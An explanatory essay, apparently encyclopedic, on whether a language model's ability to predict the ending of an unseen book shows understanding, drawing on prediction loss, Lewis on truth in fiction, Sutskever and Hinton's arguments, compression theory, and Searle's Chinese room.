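# Whether predicting the end of an unseen book shows that a model understands it

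## What is being predicted, and what understanding could mean

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and gives a probability to every word that could come next. Developers first trained the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT to do this, using enormous collections of writing. Some researchers think that if a model can predict the end of a book that was absent from its training data, it must have understood the book. Others disagree, either because they think no amount of word prediction adds up to understanding or because they think a model can reach a right answer without understanding. They disagree partly about facts, such as what a model can do with a new detective novel, and partly about words, because "predict the end" and "understand" can each mean several things.

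### Predicting the next token

The idea of predicting the next word goes back to 1948, when the mathematician Claude Shannon was working out how far a message can be compressed. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (Williamson, 2026) describes how Shannon imitated English. He opened a book at a random page, read until he found the word he had last written down, and copied out the word that followed it. For decades afterwards, language models relied on similar counts of which words follow which. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) explains that to judge the sentence "Call me Ishmael", such a model needed to know how often "me" follows "Call" and how often "Ishmael" follows "me".

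Tallies don't cover many of the phrases in a novel. Williamson, for example, searched Google for "tickled an echidna" and found no page that contained it. A large language model replaces the tallies with a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which can estimate probabilities for sequences that nobody has written before. It also uses far more of the preceding text. Roland and So write that the old standard was two previous words and that current models can take in millions, more than enough for a long novel. Novels have also been a regular part of the training data since OpenAI trained the first GPT model on about seven thousand of them, so we can't assume that a model hasn't seen a particular book.

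The model predicts tokens, which are mostly words and pieces of words, along with punctuation marks. Williamson's example splits "echidna" into "ech", "id" and "na". The model's numbers are random at the start of training, and every token is about equally likely. The training program then takes samples of real text, looks up the probability the model gave each token that actually came next, and adjusts the numbers slightly to raise those probabilities. It repeats this a very large number of times.

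The score that training improves is the prediction loss:

L = −(1/T) Σ log₂ q(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1})

Here x_1, x_2 and so on are the tokens of the text in order, T is the number of tokens, and q is the probability that the model gave to token x_t on the basis of all the tokens before it. The sum runs from the first token to the last. Taking the logarithm to base 2 puts the result in bits: a token to which the model gave a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, a probability of 1/4 costs two, 1/1024 costs ten, and certainty costs nothing. Lower is better. (Williamson adds up the terms without dividing by T. The average has the advantage that one can compare texts of different lengths.)

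An invented story of three sentences can serve as the example.

> Mara poured two cups of tea, set the tray down with the chipped cup in front of her brother, and went to fetch the sugar. While she was out, he turned the tray round. By evening Mara was dead.

Suppose that a model has the first two sentences as its context, and that one scores it on the third, counting each word and the full stop as one token. With made-up probabilities, the sum looks like this:

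| Token | Probability the model gave it | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| By | 1/64 | 6 |
| evening | 1/8 | 3 |
| Mara | 1/4 | 2 |
| was | 1/2 | 1 |
| dead | 1/32 | 5 |
| . | 1/2 | 1 |

The six tokens total 18 bits, which is a loss of 3 bits per token. The model therefore gave the whole sentence a probability of about one in 262,000, since the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. A second model that differs only in giving "dead" a probability of 1/2 has a total of 14 bits and a loss of about 2.33 bits per token.

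No model reaches zero loss on real prose. Williamson shows that even a model that perfectly matched the source of the texts would have an expected loss equal to the source's entropy, the uncertainty that remains when one knows every regularity. Someone who knew exactly what was in the chipped cup still could not know that the author would write "By evening" rather than "At six o'clock".

Tokens also differ greatly in how much knowledge and context a reader needs to predict them. Williamson contrasts two gaps for the reader to fill. The first is near the start of a light-hearted 1909 book on algebra, where there is little context and several words would fit. The second is in the middle of a proof in Robin Hartshorne's textbook *Algebraic Geometry*, where the missing token is the name of a point. Anyone with mathematical training can see that the gap needs a point. To tell which point, a reader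 must know some geometry and have read the previous page, but can then be almost certain.

### Closing words and closing events

Predicting the end of a book can mean giving a high probability to the author's actual closing words, or it can mean stating correctly what happens. A model's loss measures how well it predicts the words. A reader who correctly names the murderer before reading the last chapter has predicted what happens, but would probably do badly if asked to recite the chapter.

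Success at predicting the words does not guarantee success at predicting the event, or vice versa. If Mara's story had ended with "Her brother buried her on the Friday", she would still be dead, but the second model's high probability for the word "dead" would not have helped it predict the text. An ending can also leave its main event unstated. García-Carpintero's *Truth in Fiction Reprised* discusses "The Continuity of Parks", a half-page story by Julio Cortázar in which a man reads a novel whose events turn out to be happening around him and to lead to his own murder. The murder happens offstage, and a competent reader has to infer it. A model could give every word of Cortázar's last sentence a high probability without mentioning the killing anywhere in its output.

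Predicting the words of an ending is mathematically linked to predicting its events. A model that gives a probability to each token after any text also gives one, by multiplication, to every possible last chapter. The model's probability that the gardener did it is the sum of the probabilities of all the last chapters in which he is guilty, however they are worded. Nobody can compute that sum, but one can estimate it by having the model write several hundred endings and counting those in which the gardener is guilty. One can also ask the model who did it, though that usually requires a model that has been trained differently.

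Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training, and a model that has had no other training is hard to question. Williamson roughly describes such a model as a slightly lossy compression of the internet, likely to produce lies, insults or gibberish about as often as its sources do. Given "Who killed Mara?", it may well continue with another exam question, because exam questions often come in lists. Post-training covers the methods that make the model useful, including further training on instructions and good replies, and reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. The leading laboratories keep many of the details secret. A reasoning model has been trained further to write out intermediate steps before it answers.

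How a model was trained affects what a correct answer can show. A pre-trained model computes its probability for "dead" directly from the preceding text. A reasoning model can first write several pages about who sat where and which cup was chipped. It still produces those pages token by token, but if it then names the poisoner, its later training may be partly responsible, so its success is weaker evidence about what next-token prediction achieves by itself.

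### What is true in a story

When we ask what happens in a book, we assume the answer goes beyond the printed sentences. Poison is never mentioned in the story of Mara, yet most readers would say the chipped cup held poison. If asked, they would also agree that Mara had a liver, which isn't mentioned either.

In *Truth in fiction*, the philosopher David Lewis (1978) gives the classic account of such unstated truths. He treats storytelling as pretending to report known fact. The simplest proposal would then count something as true in the story if it holds in every possible world (a complete way things could have been) where someone tells the same story and really is reporting known fact. According to García-Carpintero, Lewis thought this suitable only for people who never tire of warning others against reading things into a text. It counts too little as true. Sherlock Holmes has only one nostril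 in some of these worlds, so it would not be true in the stories that he has two. Lewis therefore keeps only those of these worlds that differ least from a background, which can be either the actual world or the world as the author's community openly believed it to be. A belief is open if nearly everyone holds it and nearly everyone thinks that nearly everyone holds it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) collects cases that show how the choice between the actual world and shared belief as background affects what is true in a story. If the background is the actual world, Holmes has a liver, as he should, and its exact size stays open. But if Napoleon happened to have 100,001 hairs on his head at the battle of Austerlitz, that also becomes true in the Holmes stories, which seems absurd. Shared belief avoids this because nobody had a view on the number. Using the actual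 world causes a more serious problem in "The Speckled Band", where Holmes concludes that a snake climbed down a bell-rope and killed the victim. Suppose, as in Lewis's example, that the snake belongs to a species that cannot climb ropes. Then Holmes got the case wrong if the background is the actual world, but solved it if the background is what Conan Doyle's readers believed. Shared belief also gives odd results, such as making God exist in every Victorian novel whose author doesn't address the subject.

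Shared belief seems to be a better guide than fact to the solution of a mystery. A reader who rejected Holmes's answer because real snakes can't do what the story requires would get the story wrong, despite knowing more about snakes than Conan Doyle did.

In the case of Mara's tea, a heart attack might fit either the facts or common belief better than a murder, because sudden natural deaths are more common than poisonings and are generally believed to be. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, adds that readers also draw on what they have learnt from many other stories. A dragon can breathe fire in one tale largely because dragons do so in others. In the same way, anyone who has met a few fictional poisoners knows what a turned tray is for. Some of a book's content thus depends on its genre, and a reader new to the genre could miss it despite reasoning correctly.

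A narrator's statements can also be false in the story. In Lewis's example, a singer plays Ugly Dave, a stockman who boasts that he outdoes everyone at everything, and it is true in the song that Dave is lying. Some questions about a story have no answer. García-Carpintero cites the blood type of Inspector Lestrade, the policeman in the Holmes stories, and whether Mara's brother knew what he was doing when he turned the tray could be another example. A fair test of whether someone can predict an ending has to ask about something the author settles. Books differ in how far the chapters before the last one already settle it.

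### Four senses of "understand"

The thinnest sense of understanding a text is knowing what its words and sentences mean. A reader can know all of this and still be unable to tell what is happening. Zwaan and Radvansky (1998), in *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory*, reproduce a passage in which two Danish fishmongers fight. One of them has a cousin in prison, he once lived in Italy, his wife has lost her bathing cap, and her car is double-parked. Every sentence connects to the one before it, but together they describe no situation that anyone could picture.

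Psychologists who study reading usually mean more than this by comprehension. In *Toward a Model of Text Comprehension and Production*, Kintsch and van Dijk (1978) described how a reader turns a text into a coherent set of propositions and then reduces that set to its gist. In 1983, they and the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird, in separate books, proposed that readers also represent the situation the text describes. Van Dijk and Kintsch called this representation the situation model. It records who is where, who did what, and who knows what, as distinct from the wording.

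A 1972 experiment, recounted by Zwaan and Radvansky, gives reason to believe that people form a situation model, a mental representation of what a text describes. John Bransford and his colleagues had people listen to sentences such as "Three turtles rested on a floating log, and a fish swam beneath them." Many listeners later thought they had heard "beneath it" instead. Those who heard that the turtles rested *beside* the log rarely made this mistake, although the change of pronoun was the same. A fish beneath turtles that are on a log is also beneath the log, but a fish beneath turtles that are beside a log need not be. The listeners had remembered the layout but not the pronoun, so the mistake was common only when the new pronoun left the layout unchanged.

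Zwaan and Radvansky report that many researchers now equate comprehending a text with building a coherent situation model. They distinguish this model, which might represent what happened at one particular lunch, from a schema, which is knowledge of a stereotyped kind of event, such as what usually happens in restaurants. Schemas help a reader build a situation model but don't replace it. A reader with a schema for poisoning stories can guess that somebody will die without noticing details such as which way the tray was facing.

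The third sense is grasping why things happened. It overlaps with comprehension, since Johnson-Laird's definition of a situation model includes causes and motives along with time, place and persons. But a reader can keep track of the people and objects and still miss why events turned out as they did. A reader who grasps why can also say what would have happened otherwise, for example that the brother would have been the one to die if he had left the tray alone.

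Finally, understanding could mean the conscious experience of grasping something, such as what a reader feels on realizing how the tray, the cup and the death are connected.

Mara's story shows how a reader can have one of these without the next. A learner of English may know every word but lose track of the cups, so that the last sentence seems unconnected to the rest. A child may follow the cups, know that the chipped one ended up at Mara's place and that she died, and think she died of a chill. An examiner marking fifty summaries of the story may work out the poisoning step by step, explain correctly what would have happened if the tray had stayed put, and feel nothing click. A reader can also feel the click and be wrong. Someone who decides that the brother slipped poison into a harmless cup may feel it just as strongly, although this reading doesn't explain why Mara placed the chipped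 cup so carefully.

### The inference

With these distinctions in place, the argument from prediction to understanding takes two premises.

1. The model predicted the end of a book that it had never seen.
2. Nothing can predict the end of a book that it has never seen without understanding the book.

Therefore, the model understood the book.

The conclusion follows only if "predict" and "understand" each keep the same meaning throughout the argument. A low loss on the final chapter supports the first premise if predicting means giving high probability to the author's words, but the second premise is far more plausible if predicting means saying who did it and how. Similarly, someone might defend the second premise using "understand" to mean comprehension, then read the conclusion as a claim about conscious experience, which would need a separate argument.

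People who hold that accurate prediction requires understanding accept both premises. Their best-known example is a detective novel in which the next word to predict is the culprit's name. Williamson accepts at least the second premise. He writes that a system which is very good at next-token prediction "necessarily has some sort of understanding". This could be understanding in any of the four senses, and the claim is much stronger for some senses than for others.

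People who hold that predicting words is never understanding can accept the first premise but reject the second. A better score would not change their minds, because they think understanding requires something that prediction does not provide, such as a connection between words and the things they are about.

A third group treats correct prediction as evidence of understanding. They too reject the second premise, because "nothing can" is a very strong claim, and replace it with the weaker claim that a correct prediction makes understanding more likely. How much more likely depends on how thoroughly one has ruled out other routes to the same answer. The conclusion then holds only with some probability. People in all three groups can doubt the first premise, because even someone who is sure that prediction requires understanding may suspect that the training data included a summary of the book.

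## The view that accurate prediction requires understanding

The best-known argument for this view comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI. On 15 March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, he recorded a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA. In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he says that perhaps the most important difference between GPT-4 and the earlier ChatGPT is that GPT-4 predicts the next word more accurately. He argues that this matters because a network that predicts a text better also understands it better. He acknowledges that many people don't find this obvious and gives an example.

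### The last page of a detective novel

Suppose a model is given a detective novel with a complicated plot, many characters and unexplained clues. The text stops on the last page, where the detective gathers everyone, promises to reveal who committed the crime, and says, "That person's name is". The model has to predict the next word.

The example works because the sentence stops where the grammar requires a name, and the cast list narrows the choice to, for example, eight people. A model that uses only this information can do no better than give each person a probability of 1/8, for a loss of three bits on the name. To do better, it has to use information that distinguishes the gardener from the niece, which the clues provide in a fair detective novel. A model that has worked out the answer and gives the gardener a probability of 0.97 has a loss of about 0.04 bits.

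Huang concluded that the model must weigh the characters' strengths, weaknesses and intentions, which takes a fair amount of reasoning. Sutskever was more guarded, replying that reasoning isn't a well-defined concept, that networks were still worse at it than at other things, and that asking them to think out loud helps a great deal. He reported no test in which GPT-4 had read a new novel and named the culprit. The example illustrates what it would take to predict the culprit's name correctly.

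He also said that as the predictions get better, "the understanding of the text keeps on increasing". This means he doesn't have to say how good a model must be before it understands anything, but it commits him to the view that every improvement in prediction brings some gain in understanding. That is doubtful for many improvements, such as when a model lowers its loss on a novel by learning that the author often uses semicolons.

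### Text as a projection of the world

The example illustrates a more general argument. According to Sutskever, a network that learns really well which words go together also learns "some representation of the process that produced the text". He calls text a projection of the world. People have hopes and motives, they get into situations and act, and some of this ends up in writing. On this view, a model that has to predict a great deal of text does best if it learns about the people and situations behind it.

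Sutskever cited an early experiment as support. Before the first GPT model, OpenAI trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. The researchers found a single unit that tracked whether a review was favourable, although they had not given the network any labels for opinion. Pleased and disappointed customers choose different words, so a network that tracks the customer's mood predicts the rest of the review better. Sutskever also said that models trained only on text learn that red is more like orange than like blue. He thinks that facts about the visible world make their way into text slowly. A person hears about a billion words in a lifetime and needs sight to learn such facts quickly, whereas a model can train on trillions of words.

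Both examples show that training on prediction can produce knowledge of more than the words themselves, but both are much simpler than following a detective novel. The mood of a review is a single quantity that hardly changes from start to finish, and the similarity of colours is the same in every text. The reader of a detective novel has to build up a set of facts that hold only in that book and revise them over hundreds of pages.

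Sutskever put the claim more strongly to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel later in 2023: "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality", meaning the reality that led someone to write that token. He argued that people behave as they do because of their thoughts and feelings, so a model that predicts what they write must have worked out something about those thoughts and feelings. He thought a good enough model might even be able to guess what a person wiser than anyone alive would do.

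### Hinton on being "really good"

Geoffrey Hinton, who taught Sutskever at the University of Toronto and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, makes a similar claim. In a November 2023 *New Yorker* profile, he replied to people who dismiss chatbots as glorified autocomplete: "If you want to be really good, you have to understand what's being said" (quoted in Andrew Gelman's blog post *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"*). Hinton concluded that training a system to predict really well forces it to understand.

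The word "forces" refers to how training works. Training adjusts the network only to improve its predictions, with no separate target for understanding. But if only networks that understand can reach a very good score, any training run that reaches such a score must have produced a network that understands.

In a lecture the next year, Hinton explained how he thinks large language models predict words, as Buntz (2024) reports in *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI’s abilities*. He said that older autocomplete stored phrases. Given "fish and", it looked up which words often came next, such as "chips". A large language model instead converts each word into features, lets the features of different words interact, and uses these interactions to predict the features of the next word. Lions and tigers, for example, share the features of being large, carnivorous and feline.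 Hinton concluded that this process "is understanding". He traced the idea to a model he built in 1985, which had about a thousand adjustable numbers and a hundred training examples. He intended it as a theory of how people learn what words mean.

This claim differs from the one in the *New Yorker*, which was that a model needs understanding in order to predict very well. Here "understanding" names a mechanism, so even a model that uses the mechanism badly has understanding, including the tiny one from 1985. A sceptic could accept all of Hinton's description and still wonder whether the model's features include the fact that Mara's brother turned the tray. The *New Yorker* claim is therefore the one that matters for an unseen book.

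Hinton has continued to defend the view, using "understand" in more than one sense. In a 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he told the comedian Jon Stewart that Google's old keyword search didn't understand the question, because it couldn't find a document on the right subject that used different words. Understanding here is the ability to follow meaning when the wording changes, which is close to what psychologists mean by comprehension. When they discussed whether models merely perform a statistical trick, Hinton asked Stewart how he decided which word to say next, and Stewart had no idea. The blogger Scott Alexander develops this comparison with people in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. According to one theory in neuroscience, the brain also learns by predicting its next sensory input and correcting its errors, and this gives it a model of the world.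 If the theory is right, learning by prediction doesn't by itself rule out understanding.

At other times Hinton means conscious experience. At a Toronto event in June 2025 he argued that language models understand language rather than regurgitate it and that they can have subjective experiences. *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week* (Kalvapalle, 2025) reports that Hinton's former student Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, disagreed and rated them "more conscious than a rock and less conscious than a tree". Hinton discussed subjective experience again in a lecture at MIT in May 2026, saying that people have the wrong idea of how it works (MIT IMES, *Are we creating alien beings?*, 2026). Predicting a culprit's name doesn't directly support these claims about conscious experience, because a model could need to know who did it without having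 any experience of knowing.

The journalist Robert Wright draws a more modest conclusion. In *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, Wright (2026) quotes a 2018 lecture in which Hinton said that language systems work much better if people give them no linguistic knowledge. The trained system has plenty of it, he said, "but it wasn't put in by people". Wright takes this to mean that training models to predict the next word has given them a way to represent what words mean. This is the weakest sense of understanding, and a model that has it could still lose track of a plot.

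### A proof with a letter missing

Geordie Williamson's lecture notes contain a variation on the detective novel example that uses a geometry proof. Williamson wrote it to challenge the label "stochastic parrot", which critics use for a system that combines words by their statistics without grasping their meaning. The proof describes a map from a curve to a line. One sentence lists the points of the curve at which the map has a certain property, adds "but not at", and stops. The missing token is the name of the exception. The mathematics determines that token, so predicting it doesn't involve guessing what an author will do, as it does with a novelist who might cheat or change her mind about the murderer.

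Williamson argues that next-token prediction can require any amount of understanding. One can write down any question that has a definite answer, however hard, so that the answer comes next. Prediction therefore remains demanding no matter how able the predictor is. He concludes that a very good predictor must have some sort of understanding.

Predicting this particular letter correctly is weak evidence of understanding, because the proof uses only a few letters for points. If there are four, a model that predicts only that a point comes next, and treats all four as equally likely, will be right a quarter of the time and have an average loss of two bits. Naming one culprit correctly is also weak evidence. The argument depends on a predictor that gets such tokens right repeatedly.

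### Better prediction is shorter description

The link between compression and prediction is exact, and Sutskever traces his confidence in prediction to an idea about compression he had when OpenAI was starting. He told Huang that anyone who compresses data really well must extract "all the hidden secrets which exist in it".

Suppose two people have the same language model, and one wants to send the other a book using as few bits as possible. At every token, both run the model on the text so far and get the same probabilities, so the sender only has to transmit enough to identify the next token. Arithmetic coding does this using almost exactly −log₂ p bits for a token with probability p, so likely tokens take fewer bits than unlikely ones. The length of the message is therefore within a couple of bits of the model's total prediction loss on the book, which is the sum of −log₂ p over its tokens.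 For the last sentence of Mara's story, the better of the two models would shorten the message by four bits.

The receiver also needs the model, but the sender can avoid transmitting its billions of adjustable numbers, which would make the description long. Both people start with the same untrained network and the same training program, which take up little space. The sender encodes a first batch of text with the untrained network. Both then train their copies on that batch, and the sender encodes the next batch with the slightly better network. By the end, the receiver has rebuilt the trained model. The length of the full description is the length of the short program plus the losses on all the batches, so a network that learns quickly gives a short description of the text it was trained on.

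A short description of a text can depend on how the text was produced. One example is a file with the first million digits of π. Digit frequencies don't help compress it, because each of the ten digits appears about equally often. At about 3.3 bits per digit, the file takes 3.3 million bits. A program that calculates π fits into a few thousand bits and predicts every digit with certainty. Nobody could compress the file that far without finding some rule that produces the digits.

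No such rule generates a whole novel, but novels have many smaller regularities. A character who dies in chapter three doesn't usually speak in chapter four, and one who hasn't read a letter doesn't mention what is in it. A model that keeps track of who is dead and who has read the letter needs fewer bits to encode the text whenever these facts matter. The same method works for every other novel in the training data, so a network that learns it once can keep using it to save bits.

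The mathematician Ray Solomonoff turned this line of thought into a general theory of prediction in the 1960s. His ideal predictor weights every computer program that could have produced the text so far, giving a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. To predict the next token, it adds up the weights of the programs that continue with each candidate. If some program of K bits can compute the probabilities of the true source, then encoding the whole text with Solomonoff's predictor takes at most about K bits more than encoding it with the source's own probabilities, however long the text is. If K is a million and the text has a billion tokens, the average excess is no more than about a thousandth of a bit per token.

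The computer scientist Marcus Hutter based a theory of an ideal intelligent agent on this predictor. Since 2006 he has also offered prize money for compressing a sample of Wikipedia, on the grounds that compressing text well takes intelligence. The decompression program counts towards the total size, so entrants can't win by storing the text inside it.

The theory doesn't show that a good predictor understands. No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, because there is no general way to tell which programs will ever produce the next token, and training a network is a much cruder search. The guarantee also covers only the predictions, not how a system reaches them. Mathematicians know many formulas for π, and the shortest program may use a different one from the program that made the file. This needn't be a problem for comprehension, since a reader can know who committed the crime without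 retracing the novelist's thoughts. A bigger problem is that the guarantee concerns averages, so a predictor could meet it and still guess blindly at the endings. In the example above, the permitted excess of a million bits would cover blind guesses at more than 300,000 culprits at three bits each.

### Predicting can demand more than writing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that a perfect predictor of human writing would have to be more capable than the people who wrote it. He imagines a web page where each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. Someone writing a line only has to pick two primes and multiply them. Predicting the rest of the line from the product requires factoring it, and for large primes nobody knows a practical way to do that on an ordinary computer.

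His other cases are closer to ordinary writing. Scientists writing a results section report what happened in the laboratory, while a model predicting that section has to anticipate it. A writer can make a mistake without effort, but predicting it requires knowing the writer well. Someone can spend an hour writing the verses of a rap battle, but the model has to predict them with a limited number of computing steps for each token.

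The detective novel fits this pattern, although Yudkowsky doesn't use it. A novelist who decided before chapter one that the gardener was guilty doesn't have to deduce this when she types his name, but a reader has to infer it from the clues. So saying that a model only imitates how people write doesn't explain how it could get the name right, because it couldn't work out whose name to write by imitating the act of writing it.

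Yudkowsky also calls it a "naked mathematical truth" that the models' training task is harder than being a human. Commenters on the post objected that this compares a perfect score at one task with an ordinary performance at another. A person would also need superhuman abilities to predict every signal from her own retina perfectly, and people get by without doing so. A particular system should be judged by how well it actually predicts. One of the critics still accepted that training keeps rewarding better prediction after a model reaches human level, and the argument here needs only this weaker claim.

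Yudkowsky's first example also shows a weakness in Hinton's word "forces". Yudkowsky says GPT obviously won't predict the factors of large numbers. Training rewards that ability like any other, but a network that can't acquire it keeps predicting those tokens poorly and improves elsewhere. The same could happen with culprits' names.

Yudkowsky and Hinton also disagree about what successful models would be like. Hinton says they understand language in much the same way people do. Yudkowsky thinks that would be surprising because their task is so different from a human's. The argument from prediction doesn't depend on who is right, because a model might understand a plot, including who turned the tray, by means that no human reader uses.

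### What has to be true for the argument to work

Taken together, these arguments show that a predictor must understand an unseen book if two conditions hold.

1. Its predictions are close to the best that anyone could make from the text so far, including at the words that depend on the plot.
2. Nothing that such a model could have learnt gives equally good predictions at those words more cheaply than keeping track of the story does.

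Real models meet the first condition only in part. Williamson gives the usual form of the scaling laws, which describe how the loss falls as developers build larger models and train them on more text:

L(N, D) = L∞ + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, D is the amount of training data, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to experiments. L∞ is the entropy of the text. The other two terms shrink as N and D grow but never reach zero. If α were 1/3, for example, halving the second term would take a model eight times as large. Even when both terms are small, the model may still be guessing at the culprit's name, because so few words in a novel depend on who did it that they barely affect the average.

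The second condition is more open to dispute. Its defenders can at least rule out the crudest alternative, that the model has memorised a table of continuations. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 sequences of ten tokens, far more than any network could store, and ten tokens is less than a sentence. A model that predicts new text well must therefore have learnt something general. The defenders then argue that understanding is more efficient to learn than narrow tricks, because keeping track of people, places and knowledge helps with every story, while a trick that works for country-house murders is no use in a spy novel.

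But what a model learns can be general and still fall far short of understanding the story. It can be just a sense of which kind of character usually turns out to be guilty. Sutskever has since given a reason for doubt. In *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), an interview with Patel, he still described the training data as the world that people have projected onto text, but he also said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He said that a fifteen-year-old has seen only a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and doesn't make the mistakes that models make.

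Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for ten thousand hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for a hundred and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second would have the better career, and Sutskever thought that models resemble the first. He was talking mainly about the later stages of training, but the same worry applies to novels. A model that has read an enormous number of mysteries might predict well because it has seen something like nearly every plot, and then fail on one that is really new. Alternatively, models may learn to follow stories in the way the argument requires, but need far more text than people do.

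### Talking well without thinking hard

Gelman objects to Hinton's view of people, arguing that being good at autocomplete doesn't force anyone to understand, though he doesn't argue that AI can't think. In research meetings, he writes, he often works like a chatbot. A colleague describes a problem, it reminds him of something he has thought about before, and he says that. These remarks come easily and are often useful, but at some point he has to "flip the switch" and reason carefully, which feels different, as running does from jogging. He suggests that Hinton may be so used to concentrating that he doesn't recognise the shallower mode, and so credits chatbots with something they aren't doing.

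Gelman links the distinction to the psychologist William James, who thought that association only reproduces past experience, while true reasoning lets people handle unprecedented situations. A new detective novel seems to be such a situation, at least if its plot is original.

Hinton could answer that Gelman describes talking, which is a different task from predicting. When Gelman free-associates in a meeting, dozens of remarks would do equally well. A predictor has to give a high probability to the particular remark that somebody else makes next, and Yudkowsky's examples show how much harder that can be. Gelman's easy mode also involves a good deal of comprehension, because he has to follow who has which problem and what they have tried in order to be reminded of the right thing. He doesn't think hard about the problem, but he says he still understands at a shallow level.

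His colleague Bob Carpenter gives another answer in the comments on the post. He recalls a theory of Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both AI and cognitive psychology, that people who learn a skill pack chains of reasoning together until they can use them by association, without repeating the steps. On this account, Gelman's quick remarks draw on years of slow work. If training can do the same in a network, reasoning may have helped produce the network's ability even if its output is fast and associative. Simon's theory doesn't establish whether training does this.

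Part of the objection still holds. Gelman describes much of what people say and write as coming from the easy mode, so a model could presumably predict a good deal of it using nothing more than that mode. Hinton's argument then depends on the words that a writer or reader has to stop and work out, which are supposed to include the culprit's name.

### Does "really good" assume the conclusion?

The philosopher Tim Sommers charges that Hinton assumes what he wants to prove when he uses the phrase "really good". If a model predicted superbly by every available measure but turned out to have no idea what was going on in the texts, Hinton might reply that it can't have been really good. He would then be using the phrase to mean "as good as something that understands", which makes his claim true by definition. We would need to know that a model understands before we could call it really good.

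A commenter on Gelman's post similarly asks how Hinton knows that understanding is the only way to be very good at autocomplete. The commenter instead assumes that ChatGPT doesn't understand, and concludes from its skill at autocomplete that understanding can't be the only way. This reasoning is as valid as Hinton's, but the two arguments start from opposing premises, and we can't decide by logic alone which premise to reject.

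Hinton's defenders can avoid circularity by defining "really good" prediction without mentioning understanding. They might require a loss within some small margin of the best attainable, or a high probability for the right name in nine out of ten new detective novels. Sutskever's remark to Huang that understanding increases as predictions get better needs no such standard, but his remark to Patel about predicting "well" does. Even with an independent standard, they still need to support the claim that only a model that understands can meet the standard. The compression argument gives some support but not proof, because it doesn't rule out every easier way to meet it without understanding.

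Another option is to fall back on Hinton's 2024 statement that turning words into features and predicting from them simply is understanding. This definition is explicit, so no one can accuse him of a hidden assumption. But he would no longer be claiming that a model must have followed the plot to predict the ending.

The most promising reply is to drop "the only way" and say that following the story is the most efficient way for a network that has to predict a huge variety of texts. This claim allows for exceptions, and people can test it. If a model gives the gardener's name a high probability because it has followed the clues, it should also be able to answer questions about where he was and what he knew. And if someone rewrites the earlier chapters so that he spent the whole week in another town, the probability of his name should fall.

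## The view that predicting words is never understanding

Several arguments conclude that a system can't understand a text merely by predicting its words. They rest on different claims: that following rules for symbols doesn't give the symbols meaning, that nobody could learn what words are about from text alone, and that understanding includes a conscious experience. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others, though people often confuse the arguments. The arguments also differ in whether a model that repeatedly named the right culprit in unseen mysteries would be evidence against them.

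### A room that answers questions about stories

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) discussed programs built by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that could answer questions about things a story left unsaid. In one example, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but people answer that he didn't, and a program with general information about restaurants could give the same answer. Some researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the story.

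Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, and Chinese writing looks like meaningless squiggles to him. People outside pass in three batches of it, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and passing other symbols back. He doesn't know that the batches are background information, a story and some questions about the story, or that he is passing back answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, and as good as the ones he gives about English stories, which he does understand. But he still doesn't know what the Chinese story is about.

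The man in Searle's Chinese room has everything that the program could give a computer, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding, because a program has rules for handling symbols by their form, but the symbols mean nothing to whatever is running it. The symbols lack intentionality, the property of being about something, as a belief can be about a hamburger.

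The same reasoning applies to the detective novel. If the novel and the rules were in the room, the man could pass out the Chinese characters for "the gardener" without knowing that they named anyone or that there had been a murder. His correct answer would show only that the rules were good. Searle means his argument to apply to every program, so it also covers a modern model that gets its rules from training instead of from a programmer. He accepts that machines can think, since he regards the brain as a machine, but he denies that anything could think solely because it runs the right program.

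### Is the man the right place to look?

One objection, which Searle calls the systems reply, is that the man is only part of a larger system that includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. The whole system may understand Chinese even though he doesn't. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes this as a complaint that the example makes us focus on the wrong agent.

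Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. If someone says that he now contains two subsystems, one for each language, Searle replies that they are nothing alike. In English the man knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, but in Chinese he knows only which symbols follow which. Searle argues that the only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that its answers are right, and whether right answers are enough is the point in dispute. He adds that if turning inputs into outputs were enough, a stomach would understand things too.

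This answer assumes that if the man doesn't understand, nothing in him does, which is open to doubt. Suppose the rules let him answer questions in Chinese about Mara's tea. Unless the rulebook lists every possible story, he has to keep some record that changes when the brother turns the tray, and consult it when someone asks who drank from the chipped cup. He would be keeping track of the cups without knowing it. A defender of the systems reply can say that this record functions as a situation model. Searle would say that nothing in it means "cup" except to an outsider who reads it that way. The systems reply weakens the room as proof that the system can't understand, though it doesn't prove that the system does.

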